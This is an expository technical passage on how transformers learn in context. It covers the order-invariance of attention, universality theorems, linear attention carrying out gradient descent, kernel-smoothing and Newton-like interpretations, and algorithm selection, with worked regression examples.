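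Softmax attention over the examples alone has the same limitation. Repeating every example doubles both the weighted sum and the total weight that divides it, so the output stays the same. Repeating only one of several examples does change the output, because it raises that example's share of the weight. Adding layers doesn't remove the limitation. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that a transformer without positional encodings gives the same output for any two inputs with the same proportions of each symbol. Such a transformer can detect whether a string contains more *a*'s than *b*'s, but not whether the number of *a*'s is even.

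Lee and colleagues state that the Set Transformer can approximate every permutation-invariant function, but their proof replaces the softmax with a function that produces a sum. With the softmax they normally use, the network has this limitation and cannot even compute the size of a set, because duplicating every element leaves the output unchanged. The problem disappears if all sets have the same size, since the average is then the sum divided by a constant.

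One remedy is to give $\rho$ the number of examples. Dividing both sums in the posterior mean by $n$ gives

$$\hat w = \frac{\overline{xy}}{\overline{x^2} + 1/n}$$

where the bars denote averages, so $n$ is the only missing quantity. The model of Wakayama and Suzuki doesn't receive it.

Another remedy is a fixed extra token that appears once in every context. Under uniform attention its weight is $1/(n+1)$, which determines $n$. In the regression problem the token can also stand in for the prior if it contributes 1 to the average of $x^2$ and 0 to the average of $xy$, as an imaginary example (1, 0) would. With one real example, the averages are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and their ratio is 1. With two, they are (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 and (0 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4/3, and their ratio is 4/3. Both ratios equal the exact posterior mean, because a standard normal prior has the same effect on it as one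 observation of 0 at $x = 1$.

In most transformers the query also attends to its own token, which appears once however many examples there are, so that token can serve as the fixed one. Positional encodings can help too. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) points out that a signal marking only the last position is enough for counting.

### Transformers as functions of a distribution

Since softmax attention responds only to proportions, we can describe a context as a probability distribution with weight $1/n$ on each token. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, use this description to prove that transformers can approximate a very large class of functions. The target is a function $\Lambda(\mu, x)$ of the context's distribution $\mu$ and the query $x$. The theorem has two conditions:

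- All tokens lie in a closed and bounded region.
- $\Lambda$ is continuous, so that shifting every token slightly, or moving a tiny share of the weight anywhere in the region, changes the output only slightly.

Then for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a transformer, with full attention and no positional encodings, whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of $\Lambda$ for every context and every query. The same transformer works for five tokens, five thousand or a continuous distribution. If tokens have $d$ entries and outputs have $d'$, the transformer's vectors need at most $d + 3d'$ entries and each layer needs at most $d'$ heads. For one-dimensional regression, with $x$ and $y$ in each token, these limits are five entries and one head per layer at any accuracy. Earlier designs such as *Sumformer* (2023), which applies the Deep Sets form to every token, need vectors that grow with the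 number of tokens.

This result is consistent with the lower bound on the width of a summary, because that bound is for a network that pools only once. Furuya and colleagues start from simple functions, each a single attention head acting on a one-number projection of the tokens. They show that for any two different pairs of distribution and query, at least one of these functions takes different values on the two pairs. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then implies that sums of products of such functions come arbitrarily close to any continuous $\Lambda$. A deep transformer can build these products and sums layer by layer, so it can pool many times into a narrow vector and doesn't need a wide one.

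The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also gives no bound on the size of the feed-forward parts, as Furuya and colleagues acknowledge. The regression problem with a varying number of examples doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because a prompt with one copy of the example (1, 2) and a prompt with two copies have the same distribution but different correct answers. Adding $1/n$ to every token as an extra entry fixes this, as long as the labels are bounded and the inputs stay away from zero. A second theorem covers causal attention by attaching a time to each token, but it needs stronger assumptions about how the context changes over time.

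Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, proved that plain feed-forward networks with trainable activation functions can also approximate any continuous function of a context and a query. They conclude that the transformer's advantage must come from something else, such as its inductive bias or the stability of its training. This kind of universality doesn't even require attention weights that respond to content. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) reports that Deep Sets with an average in place of the sum can approximate every set function that is uniformly continuous in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much weight must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

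In *Universal Approximation of Measure-to-Measure Operators by Pushforwards*, Furuya, Nelsen and Cole (2026) consider transformers that output a whole distribution instead of one prediction. The transformer produces this distribution by moving each token to a new place, and identical tokens must move together. It therefore cannot split a single point at 0 into equal halves at −1 and 1, or change the weights of two points from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3. Bayesian updating on a finite list of candidates requires such changes of weight. Furuya and colleagues prove that approximation is possible for suitable families of distributions in which no single point carries any weight. But a real prompt contains finitely many tokens, so its distribution always consists of points with weight. A transformer can avoid the obstacle by outputting the new weights as numbers.

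*Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) bounds the squared prediction error in terms of the number of examples in the prompt, rather than only showing that an approximation exists. It constructs one transformer for a class of functions far broader than linear functions. The transformer represents every function in the class as a weighted combination of the same fixed features, and its layers compute the weights for the current task from the examples.

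## How does pooling over examples carry out gradient descent?

The universality theorems show that a transformer can compute almost any symmetric function of its examples, but not which one a trained transformer computes. For linear regression, one candidate is a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weight matrices that make a linear attention layer give the same prediction as a linear model after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The layer carries out this step by changing the numbers in its tokens, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

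### Regression prompts as a test case

The experimental set-up comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights from scratch, using only regression problems. For each prompt, they drew a vector $w$ and a list of inputs from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions, and computed the labels as $y = w^\top x$ without noise. The network had to predict each label from the examples before it. Since $w$ changed with every prompt, the network could find it only from those examples.

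Least squares, which picks the vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples, recovers $w$ exactly from 20 such examples. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Memorizing vectors from training can't explain this accuracy, because even the best of the 32 million different vectors $w$ used in training would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt.

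Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proposed in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that such a network runs a standard learning algorithm inside its layers, and proved that a transformer can do so. Their construction splits a gradient step on a single example into nine elementary operations, such as copying entries or multiplying two of them, each taking one layer. In parallel work, von Oswald and colleagues needed only one layer of linear attention for a gradient step on all the examples together.

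### A gradient step is a sum over examples

A linear model predicts $w^\top x$. Its loss on $n$ examples is half the mean squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$$

The entries of $w$ are regression weights, which describe the task. They are neither the network's weights nor the weights that attention gives to the examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which it rises fastest:

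$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

Gradient descent moves $w$ the opposite way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ controls:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top x_i)\, x_i$$

Each example contributes its input multiplied by its residual, the difference between its label and the current prediction. If $w$ starts at zero, the residuals are simply the labels. After one step, the prediction for the query is

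$$w_{\text{new}}^\top x_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

This is a formula for linear attention. Each example's value is its label, and its weight is the inner product of its input with the query's input.

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), the gradient at $w = 0$ is −(2·1 + 3·2)/2 = −4. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes $w$ to 0.4, so the prediction for the query 3 is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Attention gives the same prediction without computing $w$. It weights the first example by 1·3 = 3 and the second by 2·3 = 6, and returns (0.1/2)(2·3 + 3·6) = 1.2.

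Neither gradient descent nor attention depends on the order of the examples, because each adds up one term per example and no term depends on the example's position. This holds for gradient descent only if every step uses all the examples. Suppose the model instead starts at $w = 0$ and updates $w$ after each example, by 0.1 times the residual times the input. The order (1, 2), (2, 3) then takes $w$ to 0.2 and on to 0.72, while the reverse order takes it to 0.6 and on to 0.74. The construction of Akyürek and colleagues processes one example at a time, so a chain of such steps depends on the order, unlike the construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

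Garg and colleagues had included the one-step estimate among their baselines without describing it as gradient descent. They estimated $w$ by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the examples, which is one step from zero with a learning rate of 1. This estimate did far worse than their 12-layer transformer, so the transformer must do more than a single step.

### The matrices of the attention layer

To build the layer, let each example be one token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$ and let the query be $e_q = (x_q, 0)$. With $w$ starting at zero, the matrices are

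$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I$$

where $P$ is the output matrix, which von Oswald and colleagues call the projection. The layer then works as follows:

1. The key and query matrices erase the labels, leaving the key vectors $(x_i, 0)$ and the query vector $(x_q, 0)$.
2. The weight of each example is the inner product of its key vector with the query vector, $x_i^\top x_q$.
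3. The value matrix erases the input and reverses the sign of the label, leaving $(0, -y_i)$.
4. The layer adds up the weighted values, multiplies the sum by $\eta/n$ and adds the result to the query's token.

The query's token changes from $(x_q, 0)$ to $(x_q, -w_{\text{new}}^\top x_q)$. In the worked example it changes from (3, 0) to (3, −1.2), and reversing the sign of the last entry gives the prediction, 1.2.

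The reversed sign lets the same layer also update the examples, by subtracting the new model's prediction from each label. The token (1, 2) becomes (1, 1.6), because 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and (2, 3) becomes (2, 2.2). The examples now hold their residuals, which the next gradient step uses.

If $w$ starts at some other $w_0$, the value matrix also contains $w_0$, which makes each example's value its residual with the sign reversed. The query's last entry must start at $-w_0^\top x_q$. The construction isn't unique, since only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output. Doubling one product and halving the other also leaves every prediction the same.

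### From layers to iterations

Von Oswald and colleagues stacked their layer to get several steps. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, gave the formal proof. Their Proposition 1 concerns linear attention layers that all use the matrices above, with $w$ starting at zero and full attention among the examples. After layer $l$, the token of example $j$ is

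$$\left(x_j,\; y_j - w^{(l)\top} x_j\right)$$

where $w^{(l)}$ is the result of $l$ steps of gradient descent. The proof is by induction. Suppose the tokens hold the residuals $r_i$ of $w^{(l-1)}$. The next layer subtracts $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i r_i\, x_i^\top x_j$ from the last entry of token $j$. That sum is exactly the amount by which the next gradient step changes the prediction for $x_j$, so the new entry is the new residual. The query starts with 0 in place of a label, so its last entry is always minus the current prediction.

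In the worked example, the last entries of the tokens change like this:

| Layers | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 3) | Query 3 | Implied $w$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | −2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.075 | 1.15 | −2.775 | 0.925 | 2.775 |
| Limit | 0.4 | −0.2 | −4.8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Over successive layers, $w$ approaches the least-squares solution, $8/5$. The residuals don't reach zero because no line through the origin fits both examples. Ding and colleagues prove that every layer multiplies the difference between $w$ and the least-squares solution by the same matrix, $I - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Here that factor is 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.75, so each layer removes a quarter of the remaining distance. A learning rate of 0.4 would make the factor zero, and $w$ would reach the solution in one layer.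 With a learning rate above 0.8, the factor is below −1, and each layer moves $w$ further from the solution.

Depth also changes which sums the prediction uses. One step from zero needs only $b = \sum x_i y_i$, one of the two sums in the sufficient statistic for regression. The second step brings in the other, $A = \sum x_i x_i^\top$:

$$w^{(2)} = \frac{2\eta}{n}\, b - \frac{\eta^2}{n^2}\, A b$$

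In the example this is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Each further layer adds a higher power of $A$. Since $A$ and $b$ are sums over the examples, the prediction stays permutation-invariant at any depth.

Ding and colleagues also point out that the query must not attend to itself. Attending to itself does no harm in the first layer, because the query's last entry is 0. In the second layer that entry is −1.2, so the layer would treat it as the residual of a third example with input 3, and the prediction would be 1.56 instead of 2.1.

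### What trained networks do

The construction shows that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks with 10-dimensional inputs and 10 examples per prompt. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the regression weights from a standard normal distribution, and added no noise. Every training step used new tasks. For comparison, they tuned the constructed layer's only free parameter, the learning rate, on 10,000 tasks.

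On another 10,000 tasks, the two layers made almost the same predictions. Their predictions also changed in almost the same way when the query's input changed, which for a linear model means they used nearly the same regression weights. The loss of both layers settled at about 0.2. Least squares would have reached zero, since 10 noiseless examples determine 10 regression weights, but a single gradient step can't reach zero loss.

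Two networks can make the same predictions but compute them differently, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. After they corrected for the free scale between the two matrix products, the trained products looked like the constructed ones. They then averaged the trained and constructed weights entry by entry, and the resulting layer had the same loss as either original. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network that performs badly, so this result is stronger evidence than the matching predictions that the two layers compute in the same way.

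The two layers also failed in the same ways. When the inputs or regression weights were on a larger scale than in training, the loss of both layers rose by the same amount. When von Oswald and colleagues applied each layer repeatedly, both diverged, but when they shrank each update to 0.75 of its size, both improved steadily for 50 repetitions.

The match required varied training data. A layer trained on a very small fixed set of tasks didn't align with gradient descent, but one trained on a fixed set of more than about 2,000 tasks aligned almost perfectly.

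Deeper networks beat plain gradient descent. A network that applied one trained layer twice had a lower loss than two gradient steps with a tuned learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues could match it by adding one operation to each step, which replaces every input $x_j$ by

$$x_j - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i\, (x_i^\top x_j)$$

The combination is called GD++. The extra term is another sum over the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result either. One linear attention head can carry out both parts.

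The extra operation corrects for curvature. The regression loss is usually steep in some directions and shallow in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest, which makes progress slow in the shallow ones. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $\sum x_i x_i^\top$ measure the steepness, and the operation changes each to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues far more than small ones. With 25 examples per prompt, the eigenvalues ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7 over 10,000 tasks, and the trained network had $\gamma \approx 0.099$. By the formula, this reduces the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest from about 80 to about 16.

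Networks with five different layers also matched GD++ once each step had its own learning rate and $\gamma$, and their loss was close to 0. The evidence from the weights is weaker for these networks, because averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss. Von Oswald and colleagues left open whether a better correction for scale would prevent this.

They also tried a nonlinear task, fitting sine waves of random height and phase from 10 points. They put a feed-forward network in front of the attention layer to turn each input into a set of features, so that attention can take a gradient step for a model that is linear in those features. The trained transformer behaved much like a feed-forward network trained to do well after one gradient step on its last layer.

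Von Oswald and colleagues call such transformers mesa-optimizers, meaning trained models that themselves run an optimisation process. The term fits the single-layer case closely, because the loss, the step and the learning rate can all be read off the weights.

### What theorems establish about training

Three papers from 2023 explain why training a single layer leads to gradient descent. The simplest case needs only a short calculation. Suppose the inputs are standard normal in $d$ dimensions, the regression weights are standard normal too, and the labels have no noise. One step from zero turns the true $w$ into the estimate $\eta \bar{A} w$, where $\bar{A}$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the $n$ examples. The average value of $\bar{A}$ is the identity matrix, but $\bar{A}$ varies from prompt to prompt, and the average value of $\bar{A}^2$ is $1 + (d+1)/n$ times the identity. The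 expected squared error is therefore

$$d\left(1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\left(1 + \frac{d+1}{n}\right)\right)$$

which is smallest at $\eta = n/(n + d + 1)$. With 10 dimensions and 10 examples the best learning rate is 10/21, or about 0.48, and the error falls from 10 (for always predicting 0) to about 5.2. The best rate is well below 1 because a short prompt gives a noisy sum, and a smaller step passes on less of the noise.

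Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove that no other choice of matrices for a single linear attention layer does better. Their theorem also covers normal inputs whose variance differs between directions. Suppose two coordinates have variances 4 and 1 and the prompt is very long. A plain gradient step then multiplies the first regression weight by $4\eta$ and the second by $\eta$, so no learning rate gets both right. The optimal layer multiplies the gradient by a matrix instead of a single number, which is called preconditioning. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the best matrix is

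$$\left(\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}\, I\right)^{-1}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. For long prompts this is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$, which undoes the distortion. For short prompts the last term makes the step more cautious.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, allow noisy labels and assume standard normal inputs and regression weights. They prove that every optimal layer makes the same prediction as one gradient step. Their proof starts from the Bayes predictor, which uses the posterior mean from the previous section, or ridge regression solution. Training brings the layer's implied regression weights as close to this solution as possible, but one linear attention layer can't compute the matrix inverse it contains. Because the normal distribution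 is symmetric, the best substitute is a multiple of $\sum x_i y_i$.

The optimal layer still takes one gradient step for *linear* regression when the tasks are nonlinear, with labels that come from a random neural network whose first and last layers have standard normal weights. So a single layer carries out gradient descent as much because of its own limits as because of the tasks it trained on. It can form only weighted sums of the labels, and when the data is symmetric, the best weighted sum is a gradient step.

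Neither result covers the course of training, which might stop short of the optimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that it doesn't, under strong assumptions:

- The inputs are normal and the labels have no noise.
- The training data are unlimited.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
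- The starting weights are small and have a special form.

The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption. At the start, the value side of the layer uses only the labels, and the key and query side uses only the inputs. The initial weights therefore already have the same blocks of zeros as the final solution, so the theorem doesn't show that training produces this structure from an ordinary random start. The experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, which started from ordinary random weights, suggest that it often does.

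From such a start, training converges to the layer that Ahn and colleagues identified. If the training prompts had $n$ examples and a test prompt has $m$, it predicts

$$x_q^\top \left(\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}\, I\right)^{-1} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i$$

The length of the training prompts stays fixed in the formula after training. A layer trained on prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions takes the same small step even when a test prompt has a million examples, so its predictions come out at about 48% of the true values.

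Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use the formula to show that, with long prompts, the layer still predicts well when labels are noisy, when the regression weights differ from those in training, or when queries come from a different distribution than the examples. It predicts poorly when the distribution of the examples' inputs differs from training. If all inputs double in size, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ quadruples while the preconditioning matrix stays the same, so every prediction is four times too large. Training on prompts with many different input distributions doesn't fix this. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax and feed-forward parts did better, so these transformers must compute something other than one step with a fixed preconditioner.

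*Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* drops the assumption of unlimited training data and studies tasks whose regression weights share a simpler structure. It finds that random fluctuations in a finite training set regularise the model, restraining it much as a penalty on large weights would.

For deeper networks the theorems are weaker. Ahn and colleagues restrict each layer so that it changes only the last entry of each token and compares tokens only by their inputs. For two such layers with symmetric matrices and standard normal data, they prove that the best settings carry out two gradient steps with a separate learning rate for each coordinate. For any number of layers, they show only that the loss is almost perfectly flat at certain settings that carry out preconditioned gradient descent. If the layers may also change the inputs, and the data are standard normal,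 the loss is almost perfectly flat at certain settings that carry out GD++. Training could stop at these nearly flat points, but the results don't show that they minimize the loss or that training reaches them.

Their experiments fill part of the gap. They trained three restricted layers on prompts with 5-dimensional inputs and 20 examples. The loss fell almost to zero. The matrix in each layer approached a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}$, as the theory suggests, though the restriction had already ruled out most other algorithms.

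### What the construction assumes

The exact match between attention and gradient descent depends on several conditions, most of which ordinary transformers don't meet.

- Each token contains an input together with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on prompts with inputs and labels in separate tokens. It matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before its loss dropped, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, which suggests that the network was using that layer to join inputs with labels.
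- The attention is linear. A single softmax head fell short of a gradient step in their tests, though a second head closed much of the gap.
- The examples have full attention. Under a causal mask, Ding and colleagues show, the layers approach a solution that depends on the order of the examples.
- The step size fits the number of examples. Linear attention produces a sum, and the factor $1/n$ that turns it into an average is part of the output matrix. If that factor stays at 1/2 and the prompt in the worked example contains each example twice, the layer predicts 2.4, while the gradient step still gives 1.2. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the number of examples at 10 in most experiments, and Zhang, Frei and Bartlett by dividing by the actual number of examples inside the layer.
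- The network has trained on regression tasks. Every prompt in training was a small regression problem, and the network's only goal was to predict the missing label. Text poses no such uniform problem. Von Oswald and colleagues conjecture that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but they expect linear attention to explain only a limited part of the process.

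## Which learning algorithms do trained transformers carry out?

The order invariance of a trained transformer is no evidence that it runs gradient descent. Ridge regression, Newton's method and kernel smoothing also combine the examples through sums, so they ignore order too. They can still disagree widely. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3) from the previous section, they predict these labels for the query 3:

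| Algorithm | Prediction |
|---|---|
| One gradient step with learning rate 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Kernel smoothing with a bell curve of width 1 | 2.8 |
| Ridge regression with penalty 1 | 4 |
| Least squares, which Newton's method computes | 4.8 |

To tell the algorithms apart, researchers need other evidence, such as how fast the error falls from layer to layer or what the network does with prompts unlike those it was trained on.

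### Softmax attention as kernel smoothing

Kernel smoothing predicts a weighted average of the labels in which the examples nearest the query count most. The Nadaraya–Watson formula is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x_i, x_q)\, y_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} K(x_j, x_q)}$$

where the kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the bell curve $K(x, x') = e^{-\|x - x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, known as the RBF kernel. Its width $\sigma$ determines how far away an example can be and still count.

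When the vectors have length one, softmax weights are proportional to a Gaussian kernel of the distance between $x_i$ and $x_q$, as shown in the analysis of exchangeable tokens. The kernel equals $e^{-1/\sigma^2} e^{x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2}$, and the first factor cancels when the weights are normalized. This leaves a softmax head with scores $x_i^\top x_q/\sigma^2$ and the labels as values. Training can adjust the kernel width $\sigma$ by scaling the query and key matrices.

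A kernel smoother can't extrapolate, because its prediction is an average of the labels and so never lies outside their range. In the table, its prediction must stay between 2 and 3, while the least-squares line reaches 4.8.

### Kernel gradient descent

The same head can also be described as taking a gradient step. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, worked this out for classification. A linear classifier computes one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If its weights start at zero, each of the $C$ classes gets probability $1/C$. The residual of an example is then its label vector, with a 1 for its class and 0 elsewhere, minus $1/C$ in every entry. The $1/C$ part shifts the scores of all classes equally, which the final softmax ignores. One gradient step therefore gives the scores

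$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

which is linear attention again. Replacing the inner product with a kernel turns this into kernel gradient descent, which adjusts a whole function instead of a list of regression weights and is a form of functional gradient descent. Softmax attention also divides by the sum of the kernel values, so its scores are

$$c\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\, K(x_i, x_q)}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_q)}$$

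for some constant $c$. This equals a kernel gradient step with learning rate $\eta = cn/\sum_j K(x_j, x_q)$, which Dragutinović and colleagues call context-adaptive. It is small when many examples lie near the query and large when the query is isolated. Suppose two examples of class A have kernel values of 0.9 and one example of class B has 0.2. If the query moves away until all three values are a tenth as large, a fixed learning rate makes the scores ten times smaller, but under softmax attention they stay at $0.9c$ and $0.1c$.

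The last formula also equals $c$ times the Nadaraya–Watson estimate of each class's share near the query. For a single layer, kernel smoothing and kernel gradient descent with an adaptive rate are therefore the same computation, so no experiment on such a layer can distinguish them.

To test whether training finds this computation, Dragutinović and colleagues trained single-head layers on prompts with 100 examples and five classes. The inputs lay on the unit sphere in five dimensions, and each belonged to the nearest of five random class vectors. The researchers then searched for the values of $c$ and $\sigma$ that minimized the formula's loss. On individual prompts, the fitted formula nearly matched the trained layer in both loss and the probability it gave the correct class. Some training runs with the same architecture and task produced a different algorithm, which also ignores the order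 of the examples. These layers attended to the examples furthest from the query and counted them as evidence against their classes.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested what softmax adds to linear attention by removing its two advantages, a tunable kernel width and an adaptive learning rate, one at a time. With the width fixed at $\sigma^2 = 1$, the adaptive learning rate helped little. With a tuned width and a fixed learning rate, kernel gradient descent was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but its loss was higher because its predictions were less confident. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the width, while the adaptive rate allowed confident predictions on easy prompts without confident errors on hard ones. Linear attention did worst on classes that occupy a small, dense region. Even when the query was an exact copy of an example, many moderately close examples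 of another class could together outweigh that example.

Later steps are harder for classification than for regression, because the residuals depend on the current probabilities. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, derive the update for a model that gives each class $c$ an embedding $w_c$:

$$f(x_j) \leftarrow f(x_j) + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(w_{y_i} - \bar w_i\right) K(x_i, x_j)$$

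Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\bar w_i$ is the average embedding under the model's current probabilities for example $i$. Suppose there are two classes, with embeddings 1 and −1. An example of the first class contributes a residual of 1 when the model gives that class a probability of 0.5, but only 0.2 when the probability is 0.9. Wang and colleagues designed a network that performs several such steps exactly, by adding a cross-attention layer to each block. When they trained it on children's stories, it performed about as well as a comparable transformer with far more parameters. This result makes the update a good design for a network, but doesn't show that ordinary transformers learn it.

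### How fast the error falls with depth

Deeper networks offer a test that a single layer can't, because iterative algorithms converge at different speeds. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss. Newton's method is second-order and uses the curvature as well. For least squares it has to invert the matrix $A = \sum x_i x_i^\top$, and an iterative version approximates the inverse with matrix products alone:

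$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k A M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i x_i y_i$$

In the worked example, $A = 5$ and $\sum x_i y_i = 8$. Starting from $M_0 = 0.05$ gives $w_0 = 0.4$, the result of one gradient step with learning rate 0.1. The next three iterations give 0.70, 1.09 and 1.44, which gradient descent reaches after 2, 4 and 8 steps. In general, if the starting value matches one gradient step, $k$ iterations give the same result as $2^k$ gradient steps.

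*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of successive layers of trained transformers with those of gradient descent and Newton's method. Each middle layer improved the predictions about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. By the equality above, each such layer would multiply the number of equivalent gradient descent steps by eight, so the number of steps needed to match the transformer would grow exponentially with the number of middle layers. The transformers also performed well on inputs for which uneven curvature slows gradient descent but not Newton's method.

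This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in these networks, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, because any algorithm that converges as fast would produce the same match. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out $k$ iterations of Newton's method with $k$ layers plus a constant number, or about one iteration per layer. Each trained layer matched three iterations, so the trained layers must be arranged differently from those in the proof. These networks also differ less than they seem to from those of von Oswald and colleagues, because the GD++ rule that the latter learned also corrects for curvature.

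*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two layers of linear attention can carry out one iteration of the matrix inversion. Adding feed-forward parts lets the construction approximate a second-order method for logistic regression, which has no closed-form solution. The number of extra layers grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. Like the linear-attention construction for gradient descent, the construction doesn't show that training finds such weights.

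### Choosing an algorithm to suit the prompt

A trained transformer may run different algorithms on different prompts. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs transformers that carry out standard methods, including ridge regression, logistic regression and the Lasso, a form of regression that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. It also describes two ways a single transformer could choose between methods.

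In the first method, the network fits several candidate models to some of the examples and measures their errors on the rest. It then predicts with the best model, or with a mixture of those that did almost as well. In the second, the network tests the examples before fitting anything. For instance, one attention layer with six heads can average over the labels to check whether every label is 0 or 1. If so, the network uses logistic regression; otherwise, it uses linear regression.

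Unlike the second mechanism, the first depends on the order of the examples. Its tokens carry tags that assign them to either the fitting part or the checking part. If position determines the tags, swapping two examples across the boundary between the parts changes both the fitted models and the measured errors. The Bayes predictor for the same data doesn't split the examples this way.

Bai and colleagues tested for selection with noisy linear regression in 20 dimensions. When the noise level is known, the best method is ridge regression with a penalty that depends on that level. With 20 examples and their scaling, the best penalty is 0.01 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.25 when it is 0.5. A 12-layer transformer trained on a mixture of noise levels came close to the best possible error at both, which ridge regression with a single penalty can't do. Transformers trained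 on one noise level did worse on the other. The transformer trained on the mixture must therefore adapt to the noise in some way, but we can't tell from its error whether it compares fitted models or does something else.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, argue that such networks don't choose from a set of known methods. They trained transformers without positional encodings on three types of classification task, each best handled by a different known method. One method compares the query with every example, another compares it with class averages, and the third uses a pooled summary in the Deep Sets form. To identify what a network had learned, they fixed a few examples, varied the query and mapped which class the network chose for each query. When a network was trained on one type of task, its map matched that of the best method for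 that type. A network trained on all three types did about as well on each as a network trained only on that type.

They then tested the mixed network on a fourth type, in which the class depends only on whether the input lies within some distance of the origin. By their analysis, none of the three methods can beat guessing on this task. The network's accuracy nevertheless rose as the prompt grew longer, though it stayed below the optimum. Its accuracy on the familiar types fell when the inputs came from a different distribution than in training.

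The fourth task rules out a choice among only those three fixed methods, but the transformer could still be choosing from a longer list or blending methods. The maps also leave more than one explanation open, because two networks can produce the same boundaries on every prompt tested and differ on other inputs, as the fall in accuracy on shifted inputs suggests.

### Reading the rule from symmetrised weights

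Researchers can read the algorithm of a single linear layer from its weights, but the weights of deeper softmax networks usually look like noise. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) made these weights readable by imposing more symmetry.

The task has three classes, each with a random direction in seven dimensions. Inputs are standard normal, and each belongs to the class whose direction it matches best. A prompt contains 64 examples, one per token, and a query whose label slots hold zeros. The transformers have up to five layers in the main experiments, with one softmax attention head per layer and no feed-forward parts. They classify about as well as logistic regression fitted to the same examples.

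Without positional encodings, these networks ignore the order of the examples. But the task has two other symmetries. Renumbering the seven input coordinates shouldn't change the prediction, and renaming the classes should only rename the prediction. Ordinary training doesn't enforce either symmetry, so a network can give the right answers while storing its intermediate results in an arbitrary coordinate system that differs from layer to layer.

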